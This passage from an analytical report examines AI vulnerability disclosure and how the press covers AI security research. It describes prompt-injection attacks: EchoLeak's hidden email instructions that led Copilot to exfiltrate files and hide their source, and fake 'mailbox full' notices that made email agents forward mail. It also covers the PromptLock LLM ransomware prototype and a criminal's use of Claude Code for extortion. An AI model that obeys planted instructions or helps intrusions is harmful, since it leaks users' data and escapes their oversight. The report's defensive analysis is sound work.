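These percentages are based on very few policies, so the 71% would move by seven points if one company changed its position on prompt injection. (The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one acceptance out of seven is 14%.) The percentages also exclude companies that don't mention a given flaw. The ten explicit acceptances of prompt injection come from at most 4% of the 264 companies.

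A company may fix AI flaws even if its disclosure policy does not mention them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has such a policy but has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. Piao, Li and Woods count 115 companies that accept reports but have not updated their policies for AI. Only seven companies explicitly refuse all reports of AI flaws, and one of them, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary.

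The most common reason companies give for excluding a flaw, mentioned by eight of them, is that the researcher has not shown a real effect on security. Seven exclude behaviour they describe as expected. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because preventing them completely may be "infeasible". Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excludes ones that "cannot be fixed directly".

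Google's first argument holds when a user tricks a chatbot into writing something rude, since nobody else is affected. It does not apply to indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker and the user are different people. OpenAI's argument is a good reason not to pay a bounty for each new jailbreak, because researchers could produce them endlessly. It is a weaker reason not to collect the reports, which a developer can use to train the next model. OpenAI accepts these reports through a separate channel, without payment.

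These rules affect which flaws the public hears about, and when. A researcher who can show that an assistant leaks another customer's data will probably find a vendor willing to pay, and will then keep quiet until the fix is ready. A researcher with a jailbreak often has no such offer and no reason to wait. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that many jailbreaks end up on social media. Anyone who judges AI security by public posts will therefore see many jailbreaks and few data leaks, whatever the true proportions.

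Companies have changed these rules often. Piao, Li and Woods found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, most of them since 2023. Longpre and colleagues report that Google's current AI programme divides prompt attacks into four categories. It accepts reports in three of them and sends complaints about forbidden content elsewhere. Other recent changes respond to the many reports that researchers now write with AI. According to Lbath and colleagues, two bounty programmes have begun to require proof with every report, though nobody has measured the effect. Linux maintainers now ask researchers to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

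### How the policies compare with incidents and research

Piao, Li and Woods also compared the policies with 320 entries from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample, and with papers from four security conferences. Content problems such as discrimination, toxic text and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. Model theft and adversarial examples, which get a lot of attention from researchers and from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, together accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

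This mismatch arises partly because the database relies on news reports, which are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults a politician than a model that someone has secretly copied. Another reason is that disclosure policies invite outsiders to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, whereas many of the incidents involve no attacker. Piao, Li and Woods recognise this and recommend that companies monitor content problems separately instead of adding them to their bounties.

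They also found that policies tend to follow research by years. Academics first showed how to copy a model through its public interface in 2016, and the first companies to explicitly accept reports of this, Google and Microsoft, did so in 2023. The delay appears to have been much shorter for prompt injection, but that finding relies heavily on a policy from the software company Asana. The paper dates this policy to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another, both more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the finding deserves some caution. A late mention also doesn't prove that a company ignored the problem, because it may have accepted such reports under its general rules or handled them in private programmes.

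### EchoLeak, a flaw published after its fix

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let attackers steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, the attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When Copilot read the email, it followed the instructions to collect sensitive information from the user's files and messages, send it out and conceal where the instructions came from. The user did not have to click on anything.

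Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In those attacks, hidden text makes an assistant put private data in a link to the attacker's server, and the data escapes when the user clicks the link, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

Microsoft took five months to fix the vulnerability. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was very slow, and blamed the delay partly on how unfamiliar the problem was, since Aim had to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found related problems in May. Aim waited until the work was complete before publishing on 11 June. Five months is longer than the usual 90 days, but only about a month or two longer than the typical fix in the Zero Day Initiative's records.

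Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw "before our customers were impacted". The company was in a good position to know, because Copilot runs on its servers. But it did not say how it had checked, and outsiders have no access to the logs. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the official entry, in which CISA marked exploitation as "none" within days of publication. This means CISA had no evidence of an attack, which is consistent with Microsoft's statement but doesn't show that anyone independently searched the logs. Of the six stages of confirmation, EchoLeak reached "shown on a live product".

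The entry contains little else. Its description is a single sentence about "command injection", and it has a dash in place of the affected versions because Microsoft updates the service continuously. Customers could not learn from it when the flaw first appeared. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores measure how bad an attack could be, not whether one took place.

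Tools designed for installed software can also give misleading scores to cloud flaws. In November 2026, 17 months after Microsoft announced the fix, FIRST's forecasting model still gave EchoLeak about a 7% chance of exploitation activity, a higher score than about 94% of flaws. Such a score would be useful for a program that many customers had neglected to update, but it is of little use for a service that Microsoft has already repaired for everyone.

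### ShadowRay, a flaw the vendor disputed

Ray is a free framework for spreading AI work across many computers. For years it had no way of checking users' identities, so anyone who could reach its control page could submit a job and run code on those machines. In November 2023, its developer, Anyscale, disclosed five vulnerabilities that outside researchers had reported. It fixed four and argued that the fifth, the lack of a login, was not a vulnerability.

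TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers* quotes Anyscale calling Ray's missing login "a long-standing design decision", and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) records the same objection. Ray's documentation says Ray should run only on a strictly controlled network, so Anyscale considers exposing it to the internet a misuse. The flaw kept its CVE number but was labeled "disputed".

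In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Oligo's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* argues that the label had made matters worse, because many development teams did not know the flaw should concern them and most automated scanners did not flag it. Anyscale initially told TechTarget that it had received no reports of exploitation. After Oligo notified it of the attacks, Anyscale released a tool for checking whether a server was exposed, according to Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024).

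The attacks continued. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that Oligo found in November 2025, in which criminals mined cryptocurrency on other people's Ray servers. They limited their program to about 60% of a machine's processing power to avoid attention, and it removed rival criminals' programs. Their account at the mining service showed regular payouts. This is much better evidence of harm than exists for most attacks on AI systems, although the attackers stole computing power and did not need to deceive a model.

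Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet had grown from a few thousand to more than 200,000. They say that some of these servers are honeypots and that only "a portion" are confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, but they don't give a figure. Oligo sells software that protects such servers.

The argument over what counts as a flaw resumed that same month. On 26 November, the security company VulnCheck issued a new CVE because Ray's latest version included a login but left it off by default. Six days later, VulnCheck withdrew it at MITRE's request, under the CVE programme's policy on disputes. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two reasons: the assignment did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, and it conflicted with the existing CVE.

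Anyscale's argument is reasonable. Ray is designed to run the code it receives, and much useful software is dangerous if its owner leaves it open to strangers. If every unsafe setting counted as a vulnerability, vulnerability databases would fill with entries that no patch could resolve. But a warning in the documentation did not stop people from exposing their servers to attackers. Anyscale has since moved towards its critics' position in practice by adding a login and planning to turn it on by default.

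Vendors of AI agents can similarly argue that an assistant that can read and send email is, in a sense, working as designed when it follows instructions in a message. This argument is weaker for agents, though, because a Ray user can follow Anyscale's advice and put the server behind a firewall, whereas an email agent has to read messages from strangers to be useful.

### Email agents with CVEs and no fix

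*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 63 applications that use a language model to manage email. Most earlier attacks order the agent to do something harmful, and models often refuse. The attack messages in this study instead imitated technical notices, claiming, for example, that the mailbox was full and that the agent had to forward some emails to a backup address. The researchers used their own accounts and invented private data, and eventually took control of every application.

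Researchers reported the problem to 67 vendors: the makers of all 63 applications and of four frameworks for building agents. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application makers (29%) did. The reports led to 16 CVEs for flaws that were still unfixed when the paper came out.

The 45 vendors that had not acknowledged the risk may have been investigating, may have disagreed, or may never have read the report. Piao, Li and Woods found that more than a third of AI companies have no reporting channel, so some reports may not have reached anyone who could assess them. The low response rate is consistent with weak security practices at smaller companies, but it can't show how many vendors considered the report and rejected it.

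No patch existed for these vulnerabilities, although people often assume that a CVE means there is one. The CVEs show that someone authorized to assign them accepted the reports, not that criminals have used the method. Wu and colleagues describe their findings as "real-world threats". They tested real applications, but the victims were their own test accounts, so the attack has reached the same stage as EchoLeak.

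A fix seems possible without changing the model. The team built a prototype that checks with the mail server whether the mailbox is full, then checks whether the proposed action makes sense and is within what the user asked for. It blocked the attack in all 480 trials. The same researchers designed the attack and the defence, so an attacker who knew about the check might find a way around it. Still, the result suggests that vendors could add useful protection now instead of waiting for models that never follow hostile instructions.

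Wu and colleagues withheld the CVE numbers and the vendors' names to avoid directing attackers to unpatched products. As a result, customers can't look up whether their email agent is affected, and other researchers can't check whether a vendor has made the fix it promised.

### Comparison with ordinary software

Attackers have been observed exploiting about 6% of published software vulnerabilities, according to the Cyentia figures given earlier. At that rate, they would eventually exploit about one of the 16 email CVEs. The actual number could easily be higher, because an attacker can reach an email agent by sending it a message, or lower, because an attack on a product with few users may earn too little.

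The 6% may also become outdated. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVEs in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. They think AI tools that find flaws are a likely cause, though few records include the tool's name. If attackers kept exploiting the same number of flaws, the exploited share would fall by more than half even though no one would be safer.

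So far, the public data shows no clear change in how fast attackers move. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that entered CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication, and found a median delay of between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Cyentia found that half of exploited flaws are first attacked more than about four and a half months after publication. The two results differ at least partly because Lbath and colleagues' 90-day limit excludes all the slow cases.

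CISA's catalogue lists only flaws that have a CVE, evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, so it is a poor guide to attacks on AI products. EchoLeak has a CVE, but there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it. The email flaws have CVEs but no remedy and no known attacks. Ray's flaw has a CVE and ample evidence of exploitation, but Lumelsky and Elbaz point out that there is no particular version to upgrade to, so users have to change their settings instead. An attack that worked on a chatbot through planted web pages would probably not have a CVE.

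In ordinary software, too, reporting a flaw is often easier than getting it fixed. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes that report flaws to outside maintainers. Maintainers fixed 93% of the flaws reported from 2019 to 2021 by Google's Project Zero, whose experts investigate each flaw in detail. Anthropic used AI to find flaws in other people's software and sent 3,216 reports directly to the maintainers, who had fixed 165 (5%) by November 2026. When an outside firm reviewed Anthropic's reports first, maintainers fixed 25%. The comparison is rough because the programmes covered different software and Anthropic's reports are more recent, but maintainers can't keep up with all the reports they receive.

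### A single form for many vendors

Longpre and colleagues studied 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CISA, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know the reporting channels existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI companies share reports with competitors, even when the same attack might work on the competitors' models. A researcher who finds such an attack has to fill in a separate form for each company.

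FLARE-AI is a proposed free online form that can send one report of an AI flaw to many recipients. The researcher first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which is illegal even to submit as evidence. The answers determine the remaining questions, only six of which are compulsory. The form produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and the researcher chooses whether to send it to developers, government agencies or incident databases.

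A system like this could have helped with EchoLeak. Gruss worried that similar attacks would work on other companies' agents, and Aim hoped that publishing would make those companies "wake up". Aim could have used one form to warn them privately in January, five months before it published.

Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions of the system with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The system could also add to the overload that Lbath and colleagues describe. If sending a report to 20 companies takes one click, each company will receive more reports about products it does not make. The questions about affected systems and how to reproduce the flaw should help recipients sort the reports, but someone still has to read them and write the fix.

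### Whether early publication helps attackers

The usual objection to more openness is that criminals also read the reports. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target, so FLARE-AI does not store the reports, but each additional recipient still increases the risk of a leak.

AI has strengthened this objection. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could turn a published fix for a web browser into a working attack within hours. They also report that GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, developed attacks on six versions of Firefox using only public information. Even a brief notice that a flaw exists may now be enough for an attacker with modest skills to exploit it.

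The same tools make secrecy less effective. Coordinated disclosure assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw while the vendor works on it. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that supports this assumption, in which others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. If it becomes common for several parties to find the same flaw, long delays will do more to spare vendors embarrassment than to protect their customers from attack.

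The value of delaying disclosure also depends on what users could do with the information. Once Microsoft had fixed Copilot, publishing EchoLeak posed little risk to Copilot's users, though it could have helped people attack similar products. Criminals were already exploiting Ray, and its users could protect themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so uncertainty about whether Ray had a real flaw mostly hurt defenders.

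The email agents are the most difficult case. Withholding the exact messages makes it harder for unskilled criminals to copy the attack, but keeping the vendors' names secret probably protects people less. The paper explains the general method and reports that it worked on every application tested, so an attacker can reasonably guess that most email agents are worth trying. A customer who knew that a product was still vulnerable could remove its permission to send or delete messages until the vendor fixed it.

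## How AI security research reaches the news

Most people hear about an attack from a news story or a post summarising one, and few read the original security paper or vendor's advisory. The claim can change at each step. In the cases below, journalists made some of the changes, but companies and universities made others before any journalist was involved.

### PromptLock

In 2025, a team at New York University built a prototype of a new kind of ransomware. It contained requests in plain English instead of the ready-made code found in ordinary ransomware. As it ran, it sent these requests to a language model, which wrote code for the program to execute. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model surveyed a computer, picked out sensitive files, chose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and wrote a ransom note. In tests on three kinds of system, models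 correctly flagged between 63% and 96% of the sensitive files, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

Raz and colleagues call the program a "research prototype" in their abstract. They assumed that the attacker already had access to the computer, and they left out breaking in, spreading to other machines, evading security software and collecting the ransom, which are a large part of a real attack.

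During final testing, the team uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products and lets paying customers search other people's uploads. The team had not clearly marked the file as academic work, and the Slovak security company ESET found it on the service. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 25 August, and ESET announced the "first known AI-powered ransomware" the next day, under the name PromptLock.

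In its original post, ESET (2025) wrote that PromptLock "was not spotted in actual attacks" and was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. One clue was that the bitcoin address in the program's instructions belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous creator, whereas a criminal would have wanted the ransom for themselves.

ESET's 27 August press release was more dramatic. Its title called PromptLock "the first AI-powered ransomware", omitting the word "known". The caveat came in the last of five bullet points, which added that "the threat it represents is very real".

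Reporters treated the caveat differently. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) and The Hacker News gave it prominently. TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* included "we should all be worried" in its headline but called PromptLock a proof of concept in the text. Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, opened by reporting that ESET had found it "in the wild". That phrase implies a stage of at least "attempted in the wild" on the six-stage scale, but PromptLock had only been "shown in a laboratory", since nobody had tried to use it on a victim.

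### Corrections with new mistakes

The NYU team contacted ESET, which added a correction to its post on 3 September. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, however, ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement. If so, ESET took almost another week to tell the public.

ESET wrote that the news supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It added that "our findings remain valid" because the files were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible if "ransomware" describes what a program can do, but many readers will assume that a "case" of ransomware has a victim.

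Some of the corrections then exaggerated ESET's mistake. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* wrongly reported that ESET had announced a discovery "in the wild". iTnews wrote that ESET had judged the files to be working ransomware from malicious actors. ESET's researchers did not know who had written the program, but they had suspected from the start that it was a demonstration. Raz told reporters that the prototype was sophisticated enough to "deceive security experts", a stronger claim than ESET's original post supports. The university's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2025), reported that the NYU researchers, who had built the program, had "discovered a system" that hackers could use.

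By December, coverage of PromptLock had begun to leave out the correction. In the online summary of its report on the second half of 2025, ESET wrote that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" with the discovery of PromptLock, and did not mention NYU. Digital Watch's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat* cited the report and called AI-driven malware "an active threat", with PromptLock as the example.

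ESET's full report includes the correction, crediting the NYU team, and names two programs that query language models and that attackers had used. Ukraine's computer emergency team linked one of them, PromptSteal, to Russian spies with medium confidence. The other, QuietVault, was the malware in the Nx attack, which began the day ESET announced PromptLock. The attackers tried to use victims' AI assistants to find secrets. Much of the press was writing about PromptLock at the time, although it was a prototype with no victims.

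### Missing qualifiers and a wrong count

Google described the hidden instructions it found on the web as attempts that would manipulate AI systems "if successful". But AI News (2026) opened its article on the study with "Public web pages are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", and attributed this warning to Google's researchers. The article then describes a hypothetical case in which a recruiter's agent visits an applicant's website and emails the company's staff directory to a stranger. It does not mention that Google found mostly unsophisticated attempts, so a reader could easily believe that Google had seen attacks like this one.

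SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* covers the same study and includes both main findings in its headline. Google ended its post by predicting that the threat "will soon grow in both scale and complexity", and a hurried reporter might have led with that prediction instead.

Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" buttons reported "over 50 unique prompts from 31 companies", which became "Over 50 companies" in the OECD entry. The AI system that wrote the entry probably attached the first number to the wrong noun. People make the same mistake when they shorten a sentence that contains several figures.

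Microsoft had also dramatised its own findings. Near the start of its article, it describes a fictitious finance chief who commits millions to a fictitious supplier that a manipulated assistant recommended. Microsoft then writes, "This isn't a thought experiment," but it did not report a real customer who had lost money this way.

The headline of DigiconAsia's article on the 250-document study, *LLMs found highly vulnerable to data poisoning from just 250 malicious documents* (2025), leaves out that the poisoned models only produced gibberish. The article explains this, adds that the attack poses no immediate threat to users, and notes that larger models and more complex attacks remain open questions. But it concludes by warning that attackers could publish "just a few pages" to compromise future models, which is far fewer than 250 and goes well beyond what Souly and colleagues tested. One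 article can't show whether coverage of the study usually had the same problems.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI was behind about 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the other two at Safe Security, a company that sells AI-driven software for estimating cyber risk.

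The team labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups:

2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83%

The paper contains no test for whether an attack is AI-driven and no evidence that AI played a part in any particular attack. Its method could count all of a gang's attacks as AI-driven if one member had once used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email.

The evidence that the groups used AI at all is thin. For four of the eight, including the largest, LockBit, the paper cites CISA advisories. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that these advisories do not mention AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites an article whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the year after the attacks. The only other listed source with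 AI in its title is a report on FunkSec, a small group whose 74 attacks are 2.6% of the total.

Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 as the number of recorded ransomware events, but that figure appears to include only attacks by ten groups. A later table in the paper lists the ten, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The 539 attacks that the team did not attribute to AI-enabled groups are the 340 by a group called Play and the 199 by one called Medusa. Even if the eight groups labelled AI-enabled had used AI in every attack, the calculation would give their share of the ten groups' attacks, not of all ransomware attacks.

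The claim also became stronger within the paper itself. In the data section, the team attributes 80.83% of events to "threat actors utilizing AI". In the executive summary, this statement about the attackers becomes a claim about their methods, "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and the subtitle is similar. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, repeated the stronger version in September and assured readers that "This statistic isn't theoretical".

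Criticism spread widely in late October. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and noted that it listed Emotet, malware that had disappeared years earlier, as AI-driven. By 31 October, MIT had taken the paper offline. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that a note in its place described it as "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that one of the paper's main points was that "we should find a way to measure" the use of AI in ransomware. That goal is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper giving a percentage to two decimal places.

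The paper includes no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. Gooding explains that companies pay to join the MIT research programme that published it, and that it was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. The paper advises organisations to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, which Safe Security sells, and cites the company's blog in support, though none of this proves that Safe Security paid for the result.

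Some critics instead understated the risk. Beaumont wrote of never having seen a case of "AI ransomware", and other incident responders agreed. Yet in August 2025, Anthropic had already described a criminal who used its Claude Code agent to break into networks, steal data and write extortion notes. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports at least 17 targets, and SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* (2025) reports that some demands exceeded $500,000.

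Both accounts can be honest. An investigator at a victim's company sees stolen passwords, copied files and a ransom note, which look much the same whether a person or a model did the work. Anthropic, however, could see the criminal's instructions to Claude. The investigators' experience is good evidence against a figure of 80%, but it can't prove that the true figure is zero.

### Why the claims changed

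Reporters can easily lose a qualifier that comes late in an announcement. ESET put its caveat at the end of a list, where anyone shortening the press release from the bottom would have cut it first. Google's most cautious statements were in the middle of a long post. A source can put the qualifier in the same sentence as the claim, as in "a proof of concept for AI-powered ransomware", so that a reporter has to remove it deliberately.

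A change of unit is harder to notice because the number in the story matches the number in the source. A fact-checker who searched Microsoft's article for "50" would find it, but would have to read the next two words to see that the OECD's summary was wrong. The ransomware paper would pass the same check, since 80.83% is the figure in its table. To catch either mistake, a fact-checker would have to find out what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

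ESET treated PromptLock as a discovery because it found the file on VirusTotal, where security companies search for criminals' malware. A strange file there looks like a sign of criminal activity. Researchers usually announce their own demonstrations and explain what they built and why, but ESET announced this one first, without that information. Raz told CyberScoop that the attention had forced the research team to announce the project earlier than planned.

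Commercial interests also affect what gets attention. ESET, Microsoft and Safe Security all sell products that protect against the kinds of threat they described, and a company has little reason to write a press release about a threat that turned out to be minor. That doesn't make their data wrong, and ESET and Microsoft published the details that let readers correct exaggerated versions of their findings.

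Surveys can then make this publicity look like evidence. Gooding describes a survey, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of 1,100 security leaders ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. A trade magazine reported the result under a headline that called this ransomware a top concern "with good reason". The survey measured respondents' worry, some of which may have come from earlier headlines.

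Gooding works for Socket, which also sells security products and could benefit from redirecting attention to other threats. But anyone can check the criticisms of the ransomware paper by reading CISA's advisories and adding up the attacks in the paper's tables.

### How common distortion is

Five hand-picked examples do not show how often news coverage distorts AI security research. PromptLock and the ransomware paper are well known because something went wrong, while accurate stories about modest findings rarely lead to further coverage. Even among these examples, several outlets included ESET's caveat from the first day, and SecurityWeek reported Google's study accurately.

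A proper test of how accurately the news reports this research would start with a list of findings chosen before anyone looked at the coverage, such as every attack paper at one conference in one year. Researchers would collect all the news stories about those papers, along with any press releases. Two people would independently compare each story with its source, recording how far it said the risk had been confirmed, what its figures measured and which limits it mentioned. The press releases would show whether journalists had introduced an error or copied it. The test would also need to count the papers that received no coverage, because newspapers may distort the overall picture mainly by choosing the most alarming findings, even if every story is accurate.

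### The case for early alarm

Despite the confusion over PromptLock, Raz called its discovery "a stroke of luck" because it got people talking about defences, and said that presenting the program as in the wild "really made coverage widespread". The program had evaded all the major antivirus products, so defenders had something to learn from it. The NYU team recommended watching for unusual access to sensitive files and controlling which AI services a company's computers can contact. Both measures could also help against other malware that queries a language model.

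Waiting for a confirmed victim can leave defenders too little time. Tom's Hardware reports that a complete run of the prototype used about $0.70 worth of a commercial model, and an attacker could avoid that fee by using a freely available one. Criminals who already know how to break into companies would have little else to pay for. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers moving towards "industrial-scale application of generative models". This supports warnings made in 2025 that criminals would use AI much more. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection, because criminals can use AI heavily without attacking anyone else's AI system.

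Publicity can also push companies to act. Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, and Anyscale released its tool for finding exposed Ray servers only after Oligo told it about real attacks. Outsiders don't know what either company would have done without the pressure, and Anyscale may have responded more to the evidence of attacks than to the risk of bad press. Still, a researcher whose private report has gone unanswered for months has good reason to publicize the problem.

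But false alarms can make companies less secure. Beaumont argues that most ransomware still depends on stolen passwords and on accounts that don't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A company that believes 80% of attacks are AI-driven might buy an AI product before securing those accounts. Repeated exaggeration could also lead security teams to ignore an accurate warning.

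News outlets can warn readers early about a security risk without exaggerating it. In September 2025, SecurityWeek used the headline "PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real" to correct the false story about PromptLock, which was only a proof of concept (PoC), and to warn readers about the real attacks.
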